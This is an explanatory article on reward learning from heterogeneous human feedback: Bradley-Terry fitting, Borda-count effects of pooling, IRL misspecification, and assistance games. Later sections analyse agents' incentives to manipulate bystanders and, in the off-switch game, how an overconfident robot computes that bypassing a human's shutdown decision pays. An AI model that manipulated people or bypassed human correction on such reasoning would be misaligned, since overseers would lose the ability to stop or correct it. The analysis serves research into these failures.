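# How reward-learning agents behave when people's reward functions differ

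## What a reward learner assumes about people

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much a person or artificial agent wants it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer can write the reward function by hand for a board game, but nobody can do so for most of what people want from a machine, and attempts go wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and earns the most by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

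Reward learning avoids this by having the system infer the reward function from people's choices, demonstrations or feedback. Designers need a model of how behaviour follows from reward and, when several people supply the data, an assumption about how those people's rewards relate to one another. Most systems are built on the simplest assumption, that everyone wants the same things. That assumption is plainly false, so it matters what these systems infer and do as a result, and whether an agent would then gain from manipulating the people around it.

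### Comparisons and demonstrations

Much reward learning uses comparisons. In the set-up of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and marks the better one, or calls them equal, or declines to compare. The learner then looks for a reward function under which those choices would have been likely. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

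P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the difference between two players' points to predict the chance that one beats the other. The learner runs the formula backwards. If 73 of 100 answers favour A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. The model is still in common use, and *PrefMoE* (2026), on robust preference modelling, starts from it.

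*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the model as accommodating a noisy or unreliable labeller, which is reasonable for one person who wavers, choosing A 73 times and B 27 times. But a hundred people of whom 73 always want A and 27 always want B produce the same tally, and the learner fits the same gap of 1 between the rewards for A and B. In this one comparison, real differences between people's reward functions, or heterogeneity, look like noise.

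Reward learning from demonstrations goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The learner watches someone act and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that comparisons and demonstrations are two cases of one model. In both, a person picks an option c from a set C, with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C.

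This is the Boltzmann model of choice, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options and β = 1. In a comparison, the person sees both options in the choice set, while in a demonstration the choice set is implicit and contains every path the person could have taken. The learner assigns each candidate reward function a probability before seeing any data (the prior), then multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that function.

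Jeon and colleagues describe a small grid world with a rug in the way of a goal. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal rules out the rewards on which crossing the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration rules out more rewards, since the person could have walked somewhere else and didn't. However, designers may guess wrongly which options the person was implicitly choosing from, which makes the inference less accurate.

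The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and at high β the person almost always picks the better option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward, and that a model with a learned β can approximate many known human biases. Learning β may help less when the data come from people who want different things. Comparison data determine only the product of β and the reward gap between the options, so a large gap with a low β fits the 73 answers as well as a small gap with a high β. A model can also treat stable disagreement between people as randomness by fitting a low β, which can match the data decently without showing who wanted what.

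### The assistance game

IRL on its own leaves two things out. A robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that she wants coffee should fetch it for her, not start wanting coffee itself. And the person may know that the robot is watching, and act so as to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put both into a two-player game, cooperative IRL, which later authors mostly call the assistance game. It has these parts:

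- a set of world states, and a set of actions for the human and another for the agent;
- a rule for how the state changes after both have acted;
- a reward parameter θ, which encodes what the human wants and which only the human sees;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and that both players receive;
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor for later rewards.

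The human here is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The agent learns about her without a separate instruction to do so, because its reward depends on θ and her actions are its evidence about θ.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent starts with every value of θ equally likely. The human makes two items, and the agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. On seeing two staples, the agent concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, and its best plan is to act as if θ were the average, 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75, fifty of each 50, and ninety paperclips 15, so the agent makes 90 staples.

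Now suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples, and the agent assumes that she makes what she likes best. Making two staples is immediately worth 1.02 to her, and making one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the agent will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 immediately and gains 4.1 later. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the game's name to this incentive to behave informatively.

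For years researchers solved only toy versions of the game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled it up to house-building in Minecraft, where θ is the target house and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible targets. If their assistant builds walls too high and sees the human break one of the extra blocks, it can remove the rest. The game still has only one human, with one θ.

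### A common prior does not make people alike

In an assistance game, the human and the agent both know P₀, the common prior over reward functions. The human needs to know this prior to teach the agent, because she can't work out what it will conclude from her actions without knowing its initial beliefs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls it a "shared prior" and objects that the approach replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions.

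The objection has some force. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a block-building game with two possible target shapes, and a robot that reads the human as an expert working alone. If the robot starts with only 30% belief in the shape she wants, the most telling move she has can raise that to at most 46%. It stays below one half, and the robot builds the wrong thing whatever she does. She knows the robot's prior perfectly well and it doesn't help her. (A robot that expects her to teach escapes the trap, which is the result they were after.)

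A common prior means that a person and the agent know the same distribution over θ, while similarity concerns how one person's θ relates to another's. Either assumption can hold without the other. If two people's θ are drawn independently from the uniform prior in the office-supplies example, everyone, including the agent, knows the distribution, but the two values differ by a third of the range on average. Conversely, twins can have identical tastes but no common prior with the agent, if its designers chose a prior that neither twin has heard of.

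Assistance games don't require people's reward functions to be similar, either. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the reward parameter θ may change from round to round, and its guarantees hold even if θ in one round is unlike θ in the next. Designers add an assumption of similarity when they want to use one person's behaviour as evidence about another.

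### Three strengths of similarity

The strongest assumption is that everyone has the same reward function. Few designers state this as a belief about people; it is built into the data format. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), the standard dataset consists of triples containing a prompt, the response someone preferred and the response they rejected. The triples don't record who made the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual next step, fitting one reward model to the whole dataset by maximum likelihood. A system trained this way is a pooled learner.

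A weaker version lets people differ, up to a limit. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, call it the shared value prior (SVP) and write it as

‖θ_M − θ_T‖ < ε, for some small ε,

where M and T are two human–agent teams, each with its own θ. They propose it as a remedy for manipulation, on the argument that an agent has less reason to tamper with a stranger's behaviour if that behaviour is evidence about its own principal. In their example ε can be at most 1/18. If the human on team T then turns out to have θ = 0.3, the agent on team M concludes that its own human's θ lies between about 0.24 and 0.36. That is a great deal to learn from a stranger. It is also final, because values outside the band have probability zero and no later evidence can raise a zero. If the band is wrong, the agent has no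 way of finding out from inside the model.

A learner can also estimate from the data how similar people are. It assumes that each person's θ comes from a population distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates σ along with everything else. If σ is near zero, the model behaves like a pooled learner. If σ is very large, the learner can infer almost nothing about one person from other people's answers. In between, each person's estimate is pulled partway toward the group's, which statisticians call partial pooling. In practice, this method requires records of who gave which answer.

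The spread also shows how strong an assumption a hard bound is. With σ = 0.02, two people picked at random exceed the 1/18 limit about 5% of the time. That rises to about 69% with σ = 0.1, even though such a population is hardly polarised on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Responding, influencing and manipulating

An agent's behavior depends on both what it infers about people and what it gains by acting on them. The standard tool for analyzing those gains is the causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other variables of interest, and arrows for cause and effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define two incentives for an agent that makes a single decision.

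An agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the decision. It has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the decision can change expected utility by affecting that variable alone, with the rest held fixed. The graph shows where each incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. A control incentive requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. A response incentive requires a directed path from the variable to the decision that remains after deleting the links from observations that carry no useful information.

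*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about test results. She has a response incentive on the number of graduate students in the class, which she knows and which affects attendance. She has a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also matters, but she cannot foresee or change it, so she has neither incentive on it.

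In an assistance game, the agent normally has an incentive to respond to the human's action, because that is how it learns. It also has an incentive to influence the action if it can affect it in advance and the action affects the agent's payoff. Ward (2022), in an informal summary with the same title as the paper with Toni and Belardinelli, defines influence for games with several players. The agent influences a variable if, at an equilibrium, where no player gains by switching strategy alone, the variable would have been different had the agent played a non-optimal policy. This definition is broader than that of Everitt and colleagues because it includes side effects. Ward then defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence another player's action that leaves that player with lower utility. If the player ends up better off, it is a cooperation incentive.

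Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find no consensus definition of manipulation and sort the existing ones by four ingredients: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user. This definition and Ward's classify some ordinary cases differently. An open threat that leaves its victim worse off is manipulation for Ward, but looks more like coercion if manipulation has to be covert. Secretly steering someone toward a purchase she ends up glad of is manipulation under the covert-steering definition but not under Ward's.

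The payoff definition suits a study of incentives because anyone with a model of the game can calculate whether it applies. But the calculation requires the person's true reward function, which a reward learner is unsure of. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system may never act on an incentive if it has limited data or insufficient training.

Differences between people matter under this definition because the agent shares only its principal's reward. In a correctly specified game between the two of them, it cannot gain by leaving her worse off, but it may gain by leaving a bystander with a different θ worse off.

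The first step in building or judging such a system is to predict what the learner will infer from mixed data and how an assistant will act on a false belief that people are alike. The next is to check the agent's incentives to manipulate people and people's incentives to mislead the learner. The third is to test whether rewards differ in the population at hand and, where they do, to relax the assumption by estimating rewards that vary from person to person. Better estimates don't determine whose reward the system should serve, so someone has to choose an objective. The last step is to audit the trained model for behaviour aimed at particular users.

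## Predicting what is learned when different people's data are pooled

A pooled learner makes some errors by chance when it has little data. With unlimited data, chance has no effect, and the result depends only on how people differ, which questions they answered and which model of choice the designers assumed. Designers can therefore predict many of the errors in advance, often with simple arithmetic.

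### One question, two groups of people

Suppose option B is worth 0 to everyone, while option A is worth 10 to 20% of people and −1 to the other 80%. On average, A is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. If people answer without noise, A wins 20% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce that share only if A's reward minus B's is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will choose B.

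The size of the minority's gain doesn't affect this. If A were worth 1,000 to them, the average would rise to 199.2, but the fitted gap would still be −1.39. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This serves most users slightly better, but the students who need the money may never hear of the grant.

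Noise in people's answers helps a pooled learner recover the average reward a little, because people answer less consistently when they care less. Suppose A is worth 4 more than B to 40% of people and 2 less to the other 60%, an average of +0.4, and everyone answers with Bradley–Terry noise. The first group picks A 98% of the time and the second 12%, so A wins 46.4% of comparisons and the fitted gap is about −0.14. The sign is still wrong because the logistic curve flattens, so doubling a gap from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing A only from 88% to 98%. The curve is almost straight near zero. If the reward differences in the example were a tenth as large, the average would be +0.04 and the fitted gap +0.038. A pooled learner therefore does well on questions where everyone is close to indifferent, and badly where some people feel strongly.

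People who answer more consistently also have more influence on the learned reward. Suppose half the population prefers A by 1 and half prefers B by 1, so the average gap is 0, but the first group answers with reliability β = 3 and the second with β = 1. A then wins 61% of the comparisons, and the learner fits a gap of +0.45 in favour of A, the option the more consistent group prefers.

### Several options: the Borda count

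With more than two options, the learner has to account for many pairwise shares using a single number per option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove which ranking comes out. Write p(a, b) for the share of answers that favour a over b, with p(a, a) = ½. The Borda count of an option is its average share against all the options:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b), summing over all n options b.

By their theorem, the fitted reward of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a learner that can give each option any reward. The usual small penalty on large rewards does not change the ranking.

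The proof rests on a property of the best fit. Leaving the penalty aside, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives one equation per option:

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every c other than a.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually got, both per round of questions. The fitted rewards therefore reproduce each option's total wins, though they may mispredict every pair. Since an option's predicted wins rise with its reward, options with more wins get higher rewards.

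Siththaranjan and colleagues use the following example to show how far the learned reward can be from the average. The last column gives the solution to the equations above, with C's reward set to 0.

| Option | Worth to 60% of people | Worth to 30% | Worth to 10% | Average | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
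| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

A has by far the highest average, and 60% of people prefer it to B and to C. The learner still puts B first, because 90% of people prefer B to C, which gives B more wins in total. This failure differs from the one in the Pell Grant case, because here the majority agrees with the average on every pair. The learner would have put A first if nobody had been asked about C, so including C changes what the agent does, even though C is worst on average and the agent would never pick it.

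In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's reward for an option with that option's percentile in the person's own ranking, then averages the percentiles. Someone who would be ruined by an option counts the same as someone who mildly dislikes it, if both rank it last. This shortchanges the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues don't see it as purely a defect. A learner that gave full weight to intensity would cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences, which they consider potentially quite dangerous.

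They also checked the theorem on simulated data. Options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everybody, and an option x above 0.8 was worth 2x to half the people and nothing to the rest. Its average value is still x, so the best option on average is 1. The fitted rewards instead closely followed the Borda count. The formula gives the option at 1 a score of 0.55, the same as the option at 0.45, and gives the highest scores to the options just under 0.8, whose value everyone agrees on.

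Borda is a voting rule, so the designers of a pooled learner have chosen one, intentionally or not, as An and Du (2026) point out in their review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. The loss function determines which rule the learner follows. Other rules could be applied to the same pairwise shares, such as Copeland's, which counts the majorities that an option wins and loses and would put A first in the table.

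### Uneven questions and answers that no reward fits

Real datasets don't compare every pair equally often, and this can change the fitted ranking even when the people and their preferences stay the same. In the table's example, A overtakes B once more than three-sevenths (about 43%) of the questions compare A with B. At 80%, the fitted rewards are 1.26 for A and 0.95 for B.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley–Terry training finds the model whose predicted choice shares are closest to the observed ones. The result does not assume that a true reward lies behind the observed shares. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the special case where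 every pair appears equally often, the model's ranking is the Borda ranking.

Pukdee and colleagues also state when the fit is exact. In terms of odds, the condition is that the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C equal the odds for A over C. In the table, the first two are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so a Bradley–Terry model needs 13.5 to 1 for A over C. The actual odds are 1.5 to 1, so no reward function can match all three. The condition holds if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent, but it is doubtful when, for instance, someone makes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

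More data doesn't eliminate the error that arises when a model can't fit people's choices. Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons that no Bradley–Terry model fits, but for which they knew the best Bradley–Terry approximation. As the dataset grew from 128 comparisons to 131,072, the typical distance between the learned reward and that approximation fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the average error in the predicted choice shares fell only from 10 percentage points to 6.6. On matching data that a Bradley–Terry model did fit, the average error ended at 2.8 points.

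Pooling can produce such a misfit even if each person fits the model perfectly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated annotators who each follow a logistic model but whose tastes differ in a cycle. A simple noiseless version has three groups of equal size:

- one ranks A over B over C;
- one ranks B over C over A;
- one ranks C over A over B.

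If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, every option has the same number of wins, so the fitted rewards are all equal. These rewards imply indifference among the three options, even though every person has firm preferences among them.

A good fit also doesn't show that people agree, because any split between two options can fit exactly. The Borda result applies less directly to chatbots, since the dialogue dataset in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments has only two candidate replies per conversation, and a neural network has to generalise from one conversation to the next. A designer can use the result to predict which way such a model is likely to err, but not its exact ranking.

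### When the ranking matches the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a case in which the Borda ranking and the ranking by average reward coincide. Take each person's reward for an option and subtract the population's average for that option. If these deviations are independent from one option to the next and have the same distribution for every option, the fitted ranking is the ranking by average reward. (There is a mild extra condition, which normal and uniform deviations satisfy.)

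The difference between two independent deviations with the same distribution is as likely to be positive as negative, so the option with the higher average wins more than half of its comparisons with the other. It also does at least as well as the other does against any third option, so its Borda count is higher.

The condition is easy to break. It fails if people disagree about one option much more than about another, as in the opening example, where everyone valued B at 0 and the values for A were 11 points apart. It also fails if liking one option predicts liking another, which is normal in politics and in most matters of taste. A failure doesn't guarantee a wrong ranking, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But designers who rely on it should expect trouble on divisive questions, where they most need the answer. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the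 order of the options, not the sizes of the gaps between them.

### Why comparisons can't reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average from the same answers. Their proof needs only two options, A and B. In one population, half the people gain 3 from B relative to A and half lose 1, so B is better by 1 on average. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so B is worse by 1 on average. If people answer without noise, both populations split 50:50. A deterministic algorithm therefore gives the same output for both and is wrong about at least one. Collecting more of these noiseless answers doesn't help, because they contain no information about how much people care.

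Bradley–Terry noise does separate these two populations, because people with larger stakes choose more consistently. But other pairs of populations still produce the same data. The earlier population, with 40% at +4 and 60% at −2, chooses A 46.4% of the time, and so does a population in which everyone has a gap of −0.14. Their average gaps are +0.4 and −0.14, but the data can't distinguish them if each person answers only once.

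A second answer from each person would distinguish the two populations, because about 39% of people in the mixed population choose A both times, against 22% in the uniform one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (October 2026) studies how many repeats per person and task are needed to rank by average reward, and notes that even platforms with huge numbers of comparisons may struggle to get several from one user. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate how strong people's preferences are, and lists among its results a consistent estimate of the average preference when rewards are linear. Both proposals start from the premise that one anonymous click per person is not enough.

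### Pooled demonstrations

IRL from many people's demonstrations goes wrong in a different way. The popular version is maximum-entropy IRL. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) explains that this method treats the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. The designers describe each path c by a list of features f(c), such as its length or how close it comes to a wall, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum w · f(c). When actions have deterministic effects, the probability that the demonstrator takes path c is proportional to exp(w · f(c)).

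The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is

w · f̄ − ln Σ exp(w · f(c)),

where f̄ is the average of the features over all demonstrations. Its derivative with respect to w is f̄ minus the average features that the model predicts. At the best fit the derivative is zero, so the model's average features equal those of the data. (Many distributions over paths would match those averages, and this one is the most spread out, or has maximum entropy.) The learner uses nothing about the demonstrations except f̄. Whatever disappears in the average is lost.

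Suppose people walk past an obstacle. Half pass on the left, at lateral position −1, and half on the right, at +1. Nobody takes the middle path, at 0, which runs into the obstacle. The average lateral position is 0. If lateral position is the only feature, a weight of 0 reproduces this average. All three paths then get the same reward, so the model predicts that a third of people will hit the obstacle.

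An uneven split makes the result worse. If 60% pass on the right, the average position is +0.2 and the fitted weight is about 0.3, which gives rewards of +0.3 for the right, 0 for the obstacle and −0.3 for the left. A collision therefore scores higher than the route that 40% of people chose.

Adding features that mark what the demonstrators avoid prevents the collision. For example, an added feature could equal 1 for hitting the obstacle and 0 otherwise. Its average in the data is 0, and the learner can match that only by giving the feature an extremely negative weight. The square of the lateral position would also work. In the 50:50 case, the learned reward is then equal for left and right and much lower for the middle, which is a sensible result for the group as a whole.

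It is still wrong for someone who badly wants to go left. To fix that, the features must capture why people differ. If those who pass on the left are about to turn left, a feature that combines lateral position with the next turn lets one reward function explain both groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model, and adding this kind of feature makes that context an input. If nothing in the recorded data predicts who goes which way, changing how the paths are described will not fix the problem.

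Even with a full set of features, the result depends on how the learner weighs one group against another. If every path has its own feature, the model reproduces the share of people who took each path, so the learned reward is the logarithm of that share. Learning from such demonstrations therefore amounts to plurality voting, which counts only first choices, whereas learning from comparisons leads to Borda. The two methods can rank the options differently for the same people. Suppose 45% pass on the left, 45% pass on the right and 10% wait for the obstacle to be cleared. Those who walk past value their own side at 10, waiting at 9 and the other side at 0, and those who wait value waiting at 10 and either side at 5. Waiting is worth 9.1 on average and each side only 5. Noiseless demonstrations put waiting last, 1.5 below either side, but noiseless comparisons put it first, because 55% of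 people prefer it to the left and 55% prefer it to the right.

### Which wrong assumptions about behaviour matter

An IRL system also makes assumptions about how people pursue what they want, such as how reliably they act, how much they discount the future and what they expect their actions to do. Large errors in some of these assumptions can have little effect, while even small errors in others remove the guarantees.

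Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned under wrong assumptions about a single demonstrator, with unlimited data, still ranks policies correctly. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. A Boltzmann learner with the wrong reliability β gets the whole ranking right, because a mistaken β only rescales the reward. If the demonstrator isn't Boltzmann-rational, but takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action sometimes, the learner still identifies the best policies but may misrank the rest. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such guarantee if the demonstrator deviates from that assumption at all. The finding about β is compatible with the earlier report that overestimating it is particularly harmful. That report concerned the accuracy of the inferred reward, while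 the theorem concerns the ranking of policies when the data are unlimited and the Boltzmann form is right.

Reward learning is far more sensitive to errors about discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance between reward functions that ranges from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1. They show that even the slightest error about the discount factor or the effects of actions can produce a distance of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

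For example, someone with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent to a detour that gives a reward of −100 now and 101.01 one step later, since 0.99 × 101.01 ≈ 100. The learner therefore can't infer from her behaviour whether her reward function contains such a pair of rewards. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98, it values the detour at about −1. If the rewards were a thousand times larger, it would value the detour at about −1,000. No behaviour rules out such rewards, however large, so the possible error has no limit.

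These are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how much designers should worry about them. Hong and colleagues prove that, with continuous actions, a demonstrator whose behaviour is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model can still cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. But their construction distorts the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they think is unlikely in practice. They also show that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the error in the behaviour model under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover more inclined to choose vanilla. They report that small errors in the behaviour model did not lead to large reward errors in grid worlds or in a lunar-landing game, including with real human demonstrations.

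Skalse and Abate object that log-concavity is hard to interpret and that squared distance between rewards is a poor measure. If a reward function is multiplied by 0.001, the result and its negative are very close together by this measure, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. The objection to the guarantee is sound, but it doesn't remove the experimental evidence. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate themselves cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behaviour models led to large reward errors that shrank as the models improved. Better models of behaviour probably do help in ordinary cases, but they don't rule out a disaster in unusual ones.

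All of these results assume one true reward function, which a pool of different people doesn't have, but they still indicate which differences a pooled learner can handle. If people want the same thing but some are more careful than others, each person takes the best action most often. That action is therefore also the most common in the pooled data, so a Boltzmann learner recovers the best policies. If people want the same thing but differ in patience, a learner with one discount factor is wrong about some of them and may attribute the effects of their impatience to their reward function. If people want different things, the most common action in the data may be best only for the largest group, even if the model of each person's behaviour is accurate.

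## Predicting how an assistant acts on a false belief that people are alike

Unlike a pooled learner, an assistant usually serves one person, but it may have little data about her and a lot about other people. Designers are therefore tempted to have it infer her wishes partly from theirs. If they overstate how alike people are, the assistant gets her wishes wrong and becomes too confident about them, so it asks her less and listens to her less.

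### Learning one person's taste from a neighbour

Suppose an assistant controls the heating for a woman it has just started to serve. She likes her rooms θ degrees warmer than the usual setting, where θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The assistant has watched her neighbour for years and knows his θ exactly. His θ equals hers plus an independent normal difference with mean 0 and variance σ².

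The designers don't know σ, so they build in a guess, s. By Bayes' rule, the agent estimates her θ as w times the neighbour's, where w = 1/(1 + s²), and expects a mean squared error of s²/(1 + s²). The error it really makes is

(1 − w)² + w²σ².

With s = 0.1, w is 0.99, so the agent all but copies the neighbour.

| True σ | Squared error the agent expects | Squared error it makes | Squared error if it knew σ |
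|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 8.8 | 0.90 |

If the true σ is 1, the error is about 99 times larger than the agent expects. The agent estimates a 69% chance of coming within a tenth of a degree of what she wants, but the true chance is 8%. The prior alone gives an error of 1, and relying on the neighbour gives a larger error whenever σ exceeds about 1.01. If σ is 3, the agent would do far better to ignore the neighbour.

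Overestimating how much people differ is a milder mistake because it doesn't make the agent overconfident. When s is larger than σ, the agent's error is always smaller than it expects. With s = 1 and a true σ of 0.1, it expects an error of 0.50 and gets 0.25, which is still 25 times the lowest error it could have achieved.

More neighbours can make the overconfidence worse. Suppose ten neighbours all like the same temperature and she likes a different one. An agent with s = 0.1 that treats their differences from her as independent expects an error of 0.001. If σ is 1, the actual error is still about 1.

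Her own behaviour can correct the estimate, though slowly. Suppose each thermostat adjustment she makes gives the agent a reading of her θ with an error variance of 0.25. An agent with s = 1 gives her first adjustment a weight of 67%. An agent with s = 0.1 gives it a weight of less than 4%, and she has to adjust the thermostat about 25 times before her behaviour counts as much as the neighbour and the prior combined.

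### When the agent stops asking

An assistant that is unsure what she wants can ask. Let U be what some action is worth to her, with doing nothing worth 0, and let E stand for an average over the agent's beliefs. If it asks and she answers correctly, it acts only when U is positive, so it expects E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The value of asking first is the difference:

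E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

If the agent's belief about U is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, asking is worth about 0.083. With a standard deviation of 0.1, asking is worth almost nothing, because the agent is almost certain that the answer is yes. If interrupting her lowers utility by 0.05, the agent asks only when the standard deviation is 1.

A false belief that people are alike changes the mean of the agent's estimate as well as its spread. Suppose turning up the heating is worth θ to her, σ is really 1 and the neighbour likes his rooms 1.01 degrees warmer than usual. An agent with s = 0.1 estimates θ at 1, give or take 0.1, and turns up the heating. With the right σ, it would have estimated θ at 0.5, give or take 0.7, which leaves a 24% chance that she wants it cooler. Asking would then be worth 0.099, about twice the reward lost by asking.

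If an agent assumes a hard limit on how much people differ, as in the shared value prior, the value it assigns to asking can be exactly zero. In the office-supplies example, making 90 staples is the best choice for any θ below 0.44. With the earlier limit of 1/18 and a stranger whose θ is 0.3, the agent considers only values below 0.36 for its principal's θ, so it makes staples without asking. If her θ is 0.9, the staples are worth 9 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

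The same reasoning governs whether an agent lets someone stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. If she always decides correctly, Δ equals the value of asking. It is then positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

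If she sometimes errs, Δ can be negative. Suppose π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−4U)), so that when an action is worth 1 to her, she approves it 98% of the time. If the robot's belief about U has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, Δ is about +0.06, and the robot waits. If the standard deviation is 0.1, Δ is about −0.02, and the robot expects to do better by bypassing her, because it is sure that the action is good and would interpret any objection as a mistake.

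An agent is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent makes a mistake if it treats a competent adult the same way because it is confident about what her neighbour wants and assumes she wants the same.

Later work extends the result to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any distribution for both the beliefs and the errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a boundedly rational human, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. It also acknowledges that its assumption of a commonly known prior is unlikely to hold in practice, and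 does not resolve how to design priors that favour deferring.

### Other errors that have the same effect

Most work on assistants with wrong models studies a single human, and the error does not come from differences between people. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulate a human who gives a robot an order each round, which the robot can follow or override. When the robot's model is right and the human makes mistakes, a robot that infers her reward and acts on it eventually does better than one that always obeys. But if its reward model lacks some of the features she cares about, it disobeys more than it should and can do worse than the robot that always obeys. If the model has irrelevant extra features instead, the robot becomes more obedient and still eventually does better than the one that always obeys.

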